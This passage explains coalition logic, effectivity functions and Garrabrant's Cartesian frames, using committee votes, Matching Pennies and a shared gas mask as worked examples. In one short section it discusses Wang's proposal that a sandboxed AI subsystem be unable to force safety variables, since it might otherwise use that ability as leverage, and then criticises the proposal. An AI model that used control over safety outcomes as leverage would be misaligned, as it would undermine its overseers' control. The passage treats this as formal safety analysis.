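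We also cannot calculate the pair's extra power from the lists of what each member can force alone. Suppose the rules change so that only Cleo's vote counts. Ana and Ben can each still force only W, so their lists stay the same. But the pair, which controlled the result under the old rules, now has no say in it and can force only W too.

Goranko and colleagues give an example in which the lower bound accounts for part of what the coalition can guarantee. Two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, with three possible outcomes.

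| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | both at Bach | apart |
| Stravinsky | apart | both at Stravinsky |

Each person can force {both at Bach, apart} by choosing Bach and {apart, both at Stravinsky} by choosing Stravinsky. The intersection of these sets is {apart}, so superadditivity shows that the two together can force {apart} and the three larger sets that contain it. Together they can force all seven nonempty sets of outcomes. Superadditivity does not establish the three that guarantee they meet, which are "both at Bach", "both at Stravinsky" and "at the same concert".

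The gap arises because the worlds leave out detail. In the concert example, "apart" merges two different combinations of choices. If each combination were a separate world, the first person could force "the first is at Bach", the second could force "the second is at Bach", and the intersection would be the single world in which both are at Bach.

The committee works the same way. Ana can force the full record of the vote into {YYY, YYN, YNY, YNN} by voting yes, and Ben can force it into {YYY, YYN, NYY, NYN} by voting yes. The intersection is {YYY, YYN}. Both records are passes, so the pair can force passage. If the records are first reduced to {pass, fail}, each member's set becomes {pass, fail}. The intersection is then also {pass, fail}, which doesn't show that the pair can force passage.

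In fact, when the worlds are full records, the lower bound is exact. Let A be the set of records compatible with C's option σ, and B the set compatible with D's option τ. The records compatible with both options are exactly those in A ∩ B. Any set Z that the merged coalition can force must contain some such A ∩ B, and then

Z = (A ∪ Z) ∩ (B ∪ Z).

C can force A ∪ Z and D can force B ∪ Z, so superadditivity alone implies that the merged coalition can force Z. Every power of the merged coalition therefore comes from combining the powers of its parts.

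Chen and Ju study a general class of models in which the outcomes of individuals' actions determine the outcomes of joint actions. They recommend these models for situations where each agent changes its own component of the state, independently of the others. They also show that a model belongs to this class whenever different joint actions of all the agents have different outcomes. A secret ballot meets both conditions if the outcome is the record of the votes, but neither if the outcome is only the result.

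### Which lists come from a real game

An ordinary game always produces a playable effectivity function. Conversely, according to Pauly's representation theorem, every playable function comes from some game. If this is right, we can tell whether a proposed division of powers is workable by checking five conditions instead of searching for a procedure.

The theorem holds when the set of outcomes is finite, but Goranko and colleagues found a counterexample with infinitely many outcomes. Its outcomes are the natural numbers, and its only player can force every infinite set but no finite set. The empty coalition can force every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers.

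This function is playable. Superadditivity holds because removing finitely many numbers from an infinite set leaves an infinite set, and the intersection of two sets that each leave out finitely many numbers also leaves out finitely many. N-maximality holds because if the complement of X leaves out infinitely many numbers, then X is infinite, so the player can force it. The other three conditions are immediate.

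Yet no game matches the function. In a one-player game, each option leads to one number. If some option leads to 7, the player can force the finite set {7}, which the function excludes.

Goranko and colleagues trace the fault to what the empty coalition can force. In a game, the empty coalition has only one "option", to contribute nothing. It can force a set exactly when that set contains every possible outcome, so the smallest set it can force is the set of all possible outcomes. The counterexample has no smallest set, because any set that leaves out finitely many numbers can be made smaller by leaving out one more.

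They call a playable function truly playable if the empty coalition has such a smallest set. Kroupa and Teheux state the corrected theorem that an effectivity function comes from some game if and only if it is truly playable, and they show how to derive it from an older theorem of Peleg's.

Ågotnes and Alechina (2018) note in *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* that the extra condition holds automatically when there are finitely many outcomes. The empty coalition is disjoint from itself, so by superadditivity it can force the intersection of any two sets that it can force. Repeating this finitely many times shows that it can force the intersection of all such sets, which is the smallest set it can force. The correction therefore changes nothing for committees. It also leaves Pauly's axioms intact, because Coalition Logic cannot express the difference between playable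 and truly playable functions, as Goranko and colleagues prove.

### Four kinds of power over one result

Wang's four categories of power translate directly into forcing and preventing.

| Wang's category | Can force S | Can prevent S | Example, with S = "the motion passes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | yes | yes | any pair under majority rule |
| Positive determination | yes | no | one member when a single yes is enough |
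| Adverse determination | no | yes | one member under unanimity |
| Full inability | no | no | one member under majority rule |

"Full control" is the same as control in the theory of frames, and the category depends on both the coalition and S.

A coalition that gains members keeps any ability it had to force or prevent S. It can therefore go from full inability to any other category, and from positive or adverse determination to full control, but it cannot go from positive to adverse determination, because it would lose the ability to force S. Under unanimity, for instance, a coalition has adverse determination with one or two members and gains full control when the third joins.

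The two sides of a split can never force opposite results, so the category of one side also limits which category the other can be in. If a coalition has positive or adverse determination, the people outside it have either the same kind of determination or full inability. If one side has full inability, the other can be in any category.

Wang also proves that each category is convex. If a coalition has the same kind of power over X and over a set Z that contains X, it has that kind of power over every set in between. For example, a coalition with full inability over X and Z can neither force nor prevent either set. If X ⊆ Y ⊆ Z, a coalition that could force Y could also force Z, and one that could prevent Y could also prevent X, so this coalition can neither force nor prevent Y.

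To apply this to the committee, let X be "Ben and Cleo both vote yes" and Z be "Ben or Cleo votes yes". Ana can neither force nor prevent either of them. Under majority rule, the motion always passes if both vote yes and never passes if neither does, so passage lies between X and Z. Ana can therefore neither force nor prevent passage, and we can prove this without checking her rows for it.

The four categories add no expressive power to Coalition Logic, since they abbreviate formulas the language already has. Wang argues that full inability is still useful as a safety requirement. On this view, a secure sandbox may need an AI subsystem to be unable to force critical safety variables either way, because a system that can guarantee "no breach" might use that ability as leverage.

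Taken literally, this requirement seems too strong, because a perfect sandbox would fail it. A system fails to guarantee "no breach" only if the environment could still bring about a breach whichever option the system takes. In a perfect sandbox no breach is possible, so every option guarantees "no breach".

### One gas mask for two people

The proof of superadditivity assumed that C could play σ while D played τ. Li and Ju (2024) state this assumption formally in *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism*. A model is independent if, for any two coalitions C and D with no members in common, whenever σ is available to C and τ is available to D, the combined action is available to C ∪ D. Pauly's models are independent by definition. So are Cartesian frames, since the function · assigns a world to every pair in A × E, leaving no cell of the matrix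 empty.

In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju argue that this is too much to assume in general. They give three short examples, the last two of which come from the logician Marek Sergot:

- Two people are in a room with one chair. Either can sit on it, but they can't both sit on it at once.
- Two people are in a room with a narrow doorway. Either can walk through, but not at the same time as the other.
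- A vase stands in the middle of three positions. One person can move it to the first position and another can move it to the third, but they cannot do both.

In each case, whether one person can act depends on what the other does at the same moment. Sergot noticed this, and Chen and Ju also name Royakkers and Hughes, who had dropped the assumption in their models of action in 2001.

Li and Ju's longest example is set in a gas laboratory. An earthquake has jammed the door, a container of toxic gas is damaged, and Adam and Bob have one gas mask between them. Each can put on the mask or do nothing. In the original, the gas may or may not leak, so the example drops both determinism and independence. If we assume instead that the gas is certain to leak, only independence is in question.

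| | Bob does nothing | Bob puts on the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Adam does nothing | both die | only Bob lives |
| Adam puts on the mask | only Adam lives | (not possible) |

Adam and Bob each have an action that guarantees his own survival. Superadditivity requires that together they can guarantee that both survive. It fails here because they have only three joint actions, and none of them saves both.

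An earlier version of the story in the same paper has two masks. The empty cell then reads "both live", superadditivity holds, and the pair can save themselves.

The example depends on a particular sense of "can". Li and Ju count an action as available if the others could act in at least one way that lets it happen. In this sense, Adam can put on the mask even though Bob might be wearing it. They determine what Adam's action guarantees by looking only at the cases where it takes place.

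Under Li and Ju's definitions, two people can guarantee opposite results at the same time. Adam can guarantee "Bob has no mask" by wearing the mask himself, and Bob can guarantee "Bob has the mask" by putting it on. This cannot happen in a Cartesian frame, where every row meets every column. A guarantee in Li and Ju's sense is weaker than one in a frame. Adam's guarantee that he lives means that he lives if he gets the mask, but he may not get it.

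A coalition still keeps its guarantees when it gains members. In Li and Ju's models, every available action of a coalition can be combined with at least one available action of everyone else. So if C can guarantee S by playing σ, and D contains C, the new members can act in some way alongside σ, and the joint action still guarantees S. In the laboratory example, Adam and Bob can together guarantee that Adam lives, because Adam can put on the mask while Bob does nothing.

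However, the principle that larger coalitions keep the guarantees of smaller ones can no longer be derived from superadditivity, so Li and Ju include it as a separate axiom of their logic. The objection rules out combining the guarantees of separate coalitions without checking that their actions are compatible.

### Treating options as attempts

One could reply that although Adam and Bob cannot both put on the mask, they can both *reach* for it. If we describe their options as attempts, every combination is possible and the empty cell gets an entry. Li and Ju, following Sergot, accept that independence holds if a model includes only actions such as attempts.

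| | Bob waits | Bob reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Adam waits | both die | only Bob lives |
| Adam reaches | only Adam lives | only the quicker one lives |

The apparent failure of superadditivity disappears in this table because neither man can guarantee his own survival, though each seemed able to at the start. If Adam reaches, Bob may reach too and be quicker. The most useful thing Adam can guarantee by reaching is that one of them lives. Wang calls this positive determination, because Adam can guarantee the outcome but cannot prevent it, since Bob may reach even if Adam waits. Only the pair can guarantee that Adam lives.

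Li and Ju have two complaints about this reply. The first is that it makes availability trivial. If anyone can try anything, every joint action is available, and the model can no longer express that two people can't sit on one chair at once. A defender could answer that the outcomes still reflect such restrictions, since no entry in the table has both men wearing the mask. But anyone who wants to reason about which actions are compatible then has to work that out from the outcomes instead of reading it from the list of options.

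The second complaint is that attempts fit badly with determinism. When both men reach for the mask, it isn't settled who gets it. When Li and Ju describe the doorway example in terms of attempts, either both people fail to get through or the stronger one succeeds. A modeller can restore a unique outcome by describing the attempts in more detail, for example by separating the ways of pushing that get someone through from those that don't. A modeller can also treat nature as an extra agent that decides the outcome. Li and Ju find this second approach strained in some cases. If two people throw a vase out of a window and it breaks, it seems odd to them to say that nature helped.

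A Cartesian frame avoids at least this last difficulty, because a column doesn't have to represent anyone's action. When Adam and Bob together are the agent, the frame has one column for the case where Adam is quicker and another for the case where Bob is.

| | Adam is quicker | Bob is quicker |
|---|---|---|
| neither reaches | both die | both die |
| only Adam reaches | only Adam lives | only Adam lives |
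| only Bob reaches | only Bob lives | only Bob lives |
| both reach | only Adam lives | only Bob lives |

The remaining drawback is that somebody has to decide what happens when attempts collide, and the answer affects what each agent can force. If Adam is always quicker, the second column disappears, and he can guarantee his own survival after all. If the mask might tear when both men grab it, a third column has to include that possibility, and neither man alone can guarantee that even one of them lives. A description that marks the combination as impossible can leave out all of this information.

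## Moving a choice from the agent to the environment and back

When Ben joins Ana's coalition, his ballot moves from her environment into the agent. Garrabrant calls this internalising a choice, and calls the reverse externalising. A single person's choices can also be split between agent and environment. In an example from Rohin Shah's newsletter, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. Alice makes both decisions, but a modeller can assign either one to the agent and the other to the environment.

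### Alice's dinner

Shah doesn't specify the menu, so suppose Alice can make soup or curry, or walk to a Thai, Greek or Italian restaurant, and nothing outside her affects the result. Her frame has five rows and one column, so she can force the outcome to be in any of the 31 nonempty sets of dinners.

Garrabrant and colleagues externalise a choice by means of a partition, which divides the agent's options A into groups so that every option belongs to exactly one group. Alice's partition B has two groups, cook = {soup, curry} and eat out = {Thai, Greek, Italian}. Let A/B be the set of all plans that pick one option from each group. Formally, a plan is a function q with q(b) in b for every group b. Alice has 2 × 3 = 6 plans. The new frame is

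(A/B, B × E, ⋆), where q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e.

The environment now picks a group b as well as its old option e. The agent picks a plan q, and the world is the one the original frame assigns to q(b) and e.

| | cook | eat out |
|---|---|---|
| soup, Thai | soup | Thai |
| soup, Greek | soup | Greek |
| soup, Italian | soup | Italian |
| curry, Thai | curry | Thai |
| curry, Greek | curry | Greek |
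| curry, Italian | curry | Italian |

Shah describes this agent as a low-level policy that has to pursue whatever subgoal a high-level planning module chooses. The agent can no longer force any single dinner. It can force the dinner to come from a given set only if that set contains at least one recipe and at least one restaurant, which is true of 3 × 7 = 21 sets.

The same partition also gives the high-level module its own frame, (B, A/B × E, ⋄), where b ⋄ (q, e) = q(b) · e. This frame has two rows, "cook" and "eat out", and six columns, one for each plan. The module can force "Alice cooks", but it can't force soup, because the choice of recipe is now part of its environment.

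Internalising does the same thing on the other side of the matrix. Take a partition F of the environment's options, and let E/F be the set of plans that pick one option from each group. The new frame is

(F × A, E/F, ⋆), where (f, a) ⋆ q = a · q(f).

The agent now picks the group f as well as its old option a, and the environment determines only which member of that group occurs. In the low-level frame, the columns "cook" and "eat out" are each a separate group. Internalising the choice between them gives the agent 2 × 6 = 12 rows and leaves a single column. Only five of the twelve rows are distinct, and these are the five dinners that Alice started with.

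### Two ways to split Matching Pennies

The low-level planner can wait to choose a dinner until it knows whether Alice is cooking, because each of its plans covers both cases. This lets it respond to the choice that moved to the environment. That is natural for dinner, but in a game, being able to respond to that choice can change who controls the result.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a more general definition of externalising. It uses three sets X, Y and Z and a function f that assigns a world to each triple (x, y, z). The larger agent chooses x and y together and faces the environment Z. Once Y becomes part of the environment, the smaller agent chooses only x and faces the environment Y × Z. The worlds stay the same, and only the grouping of the three choices changes.

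Suppose Alice and Bob play Matching Pennies. Let X be the two ways Bob can place his coin and Y the two ways Alice can place hers. If we move Alice's choice from the agent to the environment, which contains nothing else, Bob faces the familiar two-by-two matrix and can force neither a match nor a mismatch.

The partition method groups the pair's four joint options by Alice's coin. One group contains the two options in which she plays heads, and the other contains the two in which she plays tails. A plan picks one option from each group, so it specifies Bob's reply to heads and his reply to tails. Bob has four such plans.

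| | Alice plays heads | Alice plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| always heads | match | mismatch |
| always tails | mismatch | match |
| copy her | match | match |
| do the opposite | mismatch | mismatch |

"Copy her" forces a match and "do the opposite" forces a mismatch, so Bob now controls the result. Both frames move Alice's coin from the agent to the environment, but Bob sees the coin before he chooses only in this one.

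The general definition covers both cases, because X can be any set. If X contains Bob's two coins, he moves without seeing the other player's choice. If X contains his four replies, the split produces the four-row table, and the two players together still have the same four joint results once we delete duplicates. Because the definition doesn't settle what the remaining agent knows, the modeller has to find that out from the rules of the game and pick X accordingly.

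Applying the partition method in the opposite order gives Alice the advantage. If Bob's coin moves to the environment, Alice's options become replies to it, and "do the opposite" forces a mismatch. The frame in which Bob can force a match describes a different game, because there Alice shows her coin first. In either game, whoever shows first can force neither result, because the environment's columns include the other player's replies, among them "copy" and "do the opposite".

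The result also depends on when the modeller deletes duplicate rows. If the only worlds are "match" and "mismatch", deleting duplicates reduces the pair's four joint options to two rows, and no grouping of those rows separates Alice's heads from her tails. The modeller therefore has to externalise her coin while the rows still distinguish the coins, and merge worlds afterwards.

### Alpha- and beta-effectivity

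Game theorists have names for these two kinds of power. An agent is alpha-effective for S if

for some a, for all e: a · e lies in S,

and beta-effective for S if

for all e, for some a: a · e lies in S.

An alpha-effective agent has one option that is good against everything the others might do, so alpha-effectivity is the same as forcing. A beta-effective agent has a good reply to each thing the others might do, but the reply may differ each time. The game theorist Robert Aumann drew this distinction around 1960, before the 1982 paper on alpha powers by Moulin and Peleg.

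If the agent sees e before it acts, its options become functions from E to A, and it can combine its good replies into one function. Beta-effectivity in the original matrix is therefore the same as forcing in a new matrix where the agent moves last. In simultaneous Matching Pennies, Bob is not alpha-effective for a match, but he is beta-effective for one because he has a matching choice for each side Alice could show.

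Alice is beta-effective for a mismatch in the same matrix, so two players can be beta-effective for contradictory results at once. Alpha-effectivity rules this out, as the committee's splits showed. Beta powers therefore can't be combined the way guarantees can. If we included them in an effectivity function, superadditivity would require Alice and Bob together to be able to force a result that is both a match and a mismatch.

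An agent fails to be beta-effective for S exactly when some column lies wholly outside S, which means that the environment can force the complement of S. Testing for beta-effectivity therefore only requires checking what the environment can force. It also follows that alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, because every column crosses every row, so if one row lies wholly inside S, no column can lie wholly outside it.

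The difference between the two kinds of power can be as large as possible. Suppose a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. Without seeing Alice's coin, Bob can guarantee only 0, the maximum over his coins of the minimum over hers. If he sees her coin first, he can guarantee 1, which is the minimum over her coins of the maximum over his.

### A last voter who sees the other ballots

Seeing the other side's move does not always help. Cleo, for example, gained no power over the result by voting last under majority rule. She is not beta-effective for either result, because her vote makes no difference when Ana and Ben agree.

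The same is true of every coalition in a committee with equal votes. A coalition of k members out of n is beta-effective for passage if the other n − k members cannot force failure. Forcing failure takes n − q + 1 members, where q is the quota, so the condition is n − k < n − q + 1, which for whole numbers means k ≥ q. The coalition needs the same number of members to force passage without seeing the other votes. A similar calculation shows that the two conditions also match for failure.

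This is because a yes vote never hurts a motion. A coalition that wants the motion to pass should vote yes whatever the others do, so it has no use for information about their ballots. But Bob's best coin depends on Alice's, just as the best choice for an umbrella carrier who wants to match the weather depends on the weather. Information adds to what an agent can force only if the right option differs from column to column.

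### What it takes to observe a fact

The theory of frames has no separate notion of looking at something, only the conditional options that an agent has. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent can observe a set S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a₂ that does the following for every e:

- if a₂ · e is in S, then a₂ · e = a₀ · e;
- if a₂ · e is not in S, then a₂ · e = a₁ · e.

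Here a₂ is the policy "a₀ if S holds, a₁ if not". The umbrella carrier who looks out of the window can observe rain, S = {ur, nr}, because the matrix has a row for the policy that each pair of options requires. For "umbrella" and "no umbrella", that policy is "umbrella only if rain". The carrier who doesn't look cannot observe rain, because its matrix has only two rows and neither is conditional.

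Under this definition, a single missing policy makes a fact unobservable. Suppose the carrier who looks out of the window acquires a raincoat, but the only new row is "always wear the raincoat". It can no longer observe rain, because it has no row for "raincoat if rain, umbrella if sun". To observe rain with three basic options, it needs all 3² = 9 combinations. An agent can lose an observation by gaining an option, although it can never lose a guarantee that way.

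The next table compares the earlier counts of controlled sets with the number of sets each agent can observe, which follows from the definition. Every agent can observe the empty set and W, since neither requires a new policy.

| Agent | Sets it controls | Sets it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Umbrella carrier, weather unseen | 2 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Umbrella carrier, weather seen | 4 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
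| Carrier and weather together | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Umbrella carrier, weather seen, meteor possible | 0 of 32 | 8 of 32 |

Garrabrant concedes that some of these results look odd. The bystander can observe everything because it has only one option, so "this option if S, otherwise this option" is always available. The agent that includes the weather can make any world happen but observes nothing of interest. The last agent can observe whether the meteor strikes, although it never exists in the world where that happens. All its options lead to the same outcome in the meteor column, so every policy conditional on the meteor is already one of its options.

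He answers that a frame describes choices, and the closest thing it has to an input is a fact that the agent can make its choice depend on. This seems fair as a definition, but it makes "observe" mean something quite different from its ordinary sense. An agent with only one option counts as observing everything, though nobody would say that a person with only one option knows everything.

### Why no agent observes what it controls

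In the table, the agents that control the most observe the least. Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both control and observe the same set, as long as the environment has at least one option.

The proof first shows that if an agent can observe S, every column lies either wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Suppose some column e is mixed, with a₀ · e outside S and a₁ · e inside it. Since the agent can observe S, it has a policy a₂ that acts as a₀ if S holds and as a₁ if not. If a₂ · e is in S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a₂ · e is outside S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so no column can be mixed.

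Now suppose the agent also controls S. Then one of its rows lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so every column is mixed, which the first step ruled out.

Shah compares the impossible policy to the sentence "this sentence is false". For the umbrella carrier, the policy would be to leave the umbrella at home if it has the umbrella with it, and to take the umbrella if it doesn't. No extra information would make this policy workable.

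The condition about the environment excludes the degenerate frames that have rows but no columns, in which the agent can trivially force, prevent and observe every set. An agent can observe and force a set S without controlling it, but only if S is inevitable. If one row lies inside S, every column has an entry in S. Since no column has entries both inside and outside S, the whole matrix lies in S.

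To observe a fact, the agent must leave it entirely to the environment and must also be able to respond to it. The carrier who doesn't look out of the window has no influence on the weather, so each column is all rain or all sun. These unmixed columns are not enough for the carrier to observe rain, because the conditional rows are missing.

### Why internalising need not undo externalising

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce internalising as the inverse of externalising. This holds for Alice's dinner, where applying the two operations in turn gave back her original frame. Shah points out that it does not hold in general, and gives the rain example as a counterexample.

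To externalise a fact such as the weather, we group together any options that never differ on that fact, and the environment chooses the group. The umbrella carrier who doesn't look out of the window cannot affect the weather with either option, so both go into one group. The environment gains nothing by choosing the only group, and each plan picks one of the two old options. The frame is unchanged because the weather was already outside the agent.

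If we now internalise the weather, the agent chooses it. The result has four rows and one column, and the agent can force rain. Externalising left no record of who used to determine the weather, so internalising cannot restore the original boundary.

Even a choice that did belong to the agent can be different after it is moved to the environment and back. Suppose Alice has only two options, cooking soup at home or going to a Thai restaurant, and the environment determines whether it rains. If we externalise whether she cooks and then internalise it again, the formulas give this frame.

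| | rain | sun | rain only if she cooks | rain only if she eats out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cook | soup, rain | soup, sun | soup, rain | soup, sun |
| eat out | Thai, rain | Thai, sun | Thai, sun | Thai, rain |

The last two columns are new. When a choice moves from the agent to the environment, the partition method lets the remaining agent respond to it. When a choice moves the other way, the method lets the remaining environment respond, so the weather can now depend on Alice's dinner. Alice can still force the same things as before, since each row contains the same worlds. The environment gained no responses in the earlier dinner example because it had only one option.

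According to Shah, an agent can observe a fact if and only if the opposite order, internalising the fact and then externalising it, returns the original frame. For the carrier who doesn't look out of the window, internalising the weather produces the agent with four rows and one column. Externalising it then groups the rows into {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. A plan picks one world from each group, so there are four plans.

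| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| ur, us | ur | us |
| nr, ns | nr | ns |
| ur, ns | ur | ns |
| nr, us | nr | us |

This is the frame of the carrier who looks. The carrier who didn't look has gained the ability to look in the process, so that frame fails the test. The frame of the carrier who looked from the start passes because it ends up with the same four rows.

### Past moves in a game of chess

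A frame whose rows are complete strategies describes the agent only before anything has happened. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant gives the example of an agent whose options cover a whole calendar year. This agent can observe only the facts it can already respond to at the start of the year, which exclude anything it learns in March.

Shah explains the remedy with a game of chess in which Alice plays white and Bob plays black. Alice knows Bob's first move when she chooses her second, but his first move isn't observable in her frame for the whole game. For it to be observable, she would need policies such as "open with the king's pawn if Bob answers with his king's pawn, and otherwise with the queen's pawn", which she can't have because she must open before Bob answers. If we externalise Alice's first move, the remaining agent makes only her later decisions and can observe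 Bob's first move.

Repeating this operation for each of Alice's moves gives a frame for each time T that externalises her first T moves. For example, in a simplified game, Alice opens with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, Bob answers with his king's pawn or queen's pawn, and Alice then moves a knight or a bishop. There are eight possible records of this game and therefore 256 sets of records.

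Before we externalise anything, Alice's strategy consists of an opening and a second move for each of Bob's two answers, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 rows. Bob's strategy consists of an answer to each opening, which makes four columns. If we externalise the opening, Alice's strategy assigns a second move to each of the four positions, so she has 2⁴ = 16 rows. Removing duplicate columns leaves four, one for each position. Externalising the second move as well leaves one row and eight columns.

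| Alice's moves externalised | Matrix without duplicates | Sets she controls | Sets she can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 × 4 | 162 | 2 |
| her opening | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 |
| both moves | 1 × 8 | 0 | 256 |

Once the opening move is part of the environment, Alice no longer controls which pawn she moved first, but she can observe the position. The sixteen sets she still controls all specify a knight or a bishop for each position. Shah notes that, in general, the agent loses control and gains observations as the game goes on. Garrabrant had already taken the theorem about observing and controlling as a hint of time's direction, since whatever an agent can observe must in some sense come before whatever it controls.

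The partition method also assumes that Alice remembers her own moves. Her sixteen plans can respond to her own opening as well as to Bob's answer, which is reasonable for a chess player who can see the board. If she forgets her own moves, the modeller should split the choices so that her replies can't depend on her opening. She then has only four rows, one for each way of responding to Bob, and can observe his answer but not her own first move.

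## How to tell whether one agent is a subagent of another

If we externalise one of an agent's choices, the agent that remains is a subagent by construction. But often we start with two frames over the same worlds, such as a matrix for a sales department and another for a corporation, and want to know whether the department could be part of the corporation. To find out, we look for ways to translate one matrix into the other.

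### Translating one frame into another

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same set of worlds. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for all a in A and all f in F.

The function g turns each option of C's agent into an option of D's agent. The function h turns each option of D's environment into an option of C's environment. Suppose C's agent picks a and D's environment picks f. We can translate f with h and look up the world in C's matrix, or translate a with g and look up the world in D's matrix. The equation requires both lookups to give the same world. Garrabrant describes a morphism as an interface through which C's agent can play against D's environment, while each side sees only the moves of its own game.

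Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the driver who discovers a country road. Translating each old road and each kind of weather into itself gives a morphism from the frame with two roads to the frame with three. There is no morphism in the opposite direction, because the country road is worth 6 in any weather. It would have to translate into a row of 6s, which neither old road has.

### The covering test

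C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if for every e in E there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an f in F such that h(f) = e. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, an online list of the definitions in Garrabrant's sequence, calls this the covering definition because the morphisms together must cover every column of C, though different columns may need different morphisms.

Searching for g alone is easier in practice. Each choice of g assigns an option of D to every option of C. Each column f of D then produces a new column, whose entry in row a is g(a) ⋆ f. A choice of g is allowed if every column it produces occurs in C. C is a subagent of D if the allowed choices together produce all of C's columns.

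Let C be Ana's frame under majority rule and D the frame of the whole committee, both over {pass, fail} and without duplicates. The committee has two options, "pass" and "fail", and one column. g can map each of Ana's two ballots to either option, so there are four candidates for g, and each produces one column.

| Ana's yes becomes | Ana's no becomes | Matching column in Ana's matrix |
|---|---|---|
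| pass | pass | both others yes |
| pass | fail | others split |
| fail | fail | both others no |
| fail | pass | none |

The top three candidates are allowed, and together they produce all three of Ana's columns, so Ana is a subagent of the committee. Each of these candidates corresponds to a way Ben and Cleo might vote. The bottom one would make the committee do the opposite of whatever Ana votes for, which no votes by Ben and Cleo can do.

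The committee is not a subagent of Ana. Ana's matrix has a column in which every entry is pass, so any translation of the committee's two options into Ana's ballots produces the column (pass, pass). The committee's matrix does not contain that column, because its only column is (pass, fail).

Garrabrant and colleagues remark in the 2021 paper that the covering definition amounts to a single morphism whose h reaches every column of C. That is too strong, because the committee has one column, so a single h reaches only one of Ana's three, yet she passes the test. The paper's proofs rely only on the version that begins "for every e".

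### A game whose stakes are the larger agent's choice

The currying definition is equivalent, and it is closer to what people usually mean by a part. It treats the larger agent's options as if they were worlds. C is a subagent of D if there is a frame Z = (A, X, ⋄), with options of D as its entries, such that C is the same, up to duplicates, as the frame

(A, X × F, •), where a • (x, f) = (a ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

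C's agent plays a game whose outcome is D's choice. It picks a, and everything else that goes into D's decision determines x. Together, a and x determine D's option a ⋄ x, which is then combined with D's environment f.

The version of the committee with a court is a good example because there the committee has its own environment. The game Z between Ana and the other two voters determines which option the committee takes.

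| | both others yes | others split | both others no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana yes | enough yes votes | enough yes votes | too few |
| Ana no | enough yes votes | too few | too few |

The committee then faces a court that may let the vote stand or annul it. Combining the three columns of Z with the court's two gives six columns for Ana. The three in which the court annuls the vote are identical, so four distinct columns remain.

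| | both others yes, vote stands | others split, vote stands | both others no, vote stands | court annuls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana yes | pass | pass | fail | void |
| Ana no | pass | fail | fail | void |

We would get the same matrix by writing down Ana's frame directly. Garrabrant and colleagues compare moving from Z to the last table with zooming out. Up close, a player interacts only with the team, but in the wider view, the player's environment consists of the other team members and everything the team faces.

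To get from the covering definition to the currying definition, let X be the set of all morphisms from C to D, and let a ⋄ (g, h) = g(a). The column labelled ((g, h), f) in the combined frame is the same as the column h(f) in C. By the covering test, every column of C appears this way, so the two frames differ only in duplicate columns. Conversely, each x in X gives a morphism that sends a to a ⋄ x and f to (x, f), and these morphisms cover all the columns. A morphism from a part to a whole therefore amounts to one way for the rest of the whole to behave, as in Ana's case.

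The subagent relation is transitive because games of this kind can be nested. If a personal assistant's choices help determine what the sales department does, and the department's choices help determine what the corporation does, then the assistant's choices help determine what the corporation does. Every agent is also a subagent of itself and of the all-inclusive agent that picks the world directly.

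### A subagent can force nothing new

If C is a subagent of D, and C has at least one possible environment, then D can force every set that C can force. Since C has an environment to cover, the covering test supplies at least one morphism (g, h). Suppose option a forces S in C. Then for every f in F,

g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f),

and the right-hand side is in S because a leads into S whatever the environment does. So g(a) forces S in D. As with larger coalitions, the same holds for preventing and controlling.

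The proof needs only one morphism, and *Cartesian Frames Definitions* even defines forcing in terms of morphisms. The definition uses a bystander with one option and one column for each world in S. An agent can force S exactly when there is a morphism from the bystander's frame to the agent's. The function g picks out a row of the agent's matrix, and the equation requires every entry in that row to be a world in S.

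The condition about environments excludes the degenerate agent that has an option but no environments. Such an agent therefore forces every set, and it passes the covering test against any D because it has no environments to cover.

We can now rule out many candidates without looking for morphisms. For example, Ana and Ben together can force passage but Ana alone cannot, so the pair is not a subagent of Ana. However, equal guarantees do not imply subagency. In Matching Pennies, with 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, we can compare Bob, who plays without seeing the other coin, with a spectator who cannot influence the game.

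| Bob | other player heads | other player tails |
|---|---|---|
| heads | 0 | 1 |
| tails | 1 | 0 |

| Spectator | match | mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| watch | 0 | 1 |

Bob and the spectator can force exactly the same sets, namely {0, 1} and nothing else. Yet Bob is not a subagent of the spectator. Both of his options would have to translate into "watch", and the column "match" would then produce (0, 0). Bob's columns are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The currying definition makes the reason plain. A game whose stakes are the spectator's choice has nothing at stake, because the spectator has only one option. Anyone who plays it is as powerless as the spectator, whereas Bob changes the result in every column by turning over his coin. (The spectator *is* a subagent of Bob. If "watch" translates into "heads", Bob's two columns produce both of the spectator's.)

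Morphisms also preserve beta-effectivity, the power to reply well to whatever the environment does. If C has a good reply to h(f), then g turns it into a good reply to f. Bob can reply to either column with a match and the spectator cannot, which is another proof that Bob is not the spectator's subagent.

Even if D passes both comparisons, C may not be its subagent. Like Bob, an agent with the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) can force neither result and has a good reply in every column whichever result it wants. But Bob's two options always give opposite results, so for Bob to be its subagent, they would have to translate into two opposite rows, and this agent has none.

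### Team members and committed agents

The definition covers two relations that don't obviously belong together. One is between a part and a whole, such as a footballer and a team. The other is between a narrower version of an agent and the original, such as a person who has ruled out taking taxis and the person they were before. Garrabrant makes the philosophical claim that we should think of these primarily as one concept, and offers the definition's simplicity as partial support. Rohin Shah found the general definition so unintuitive that he left it out of his newsletter and explained the two relations separately.

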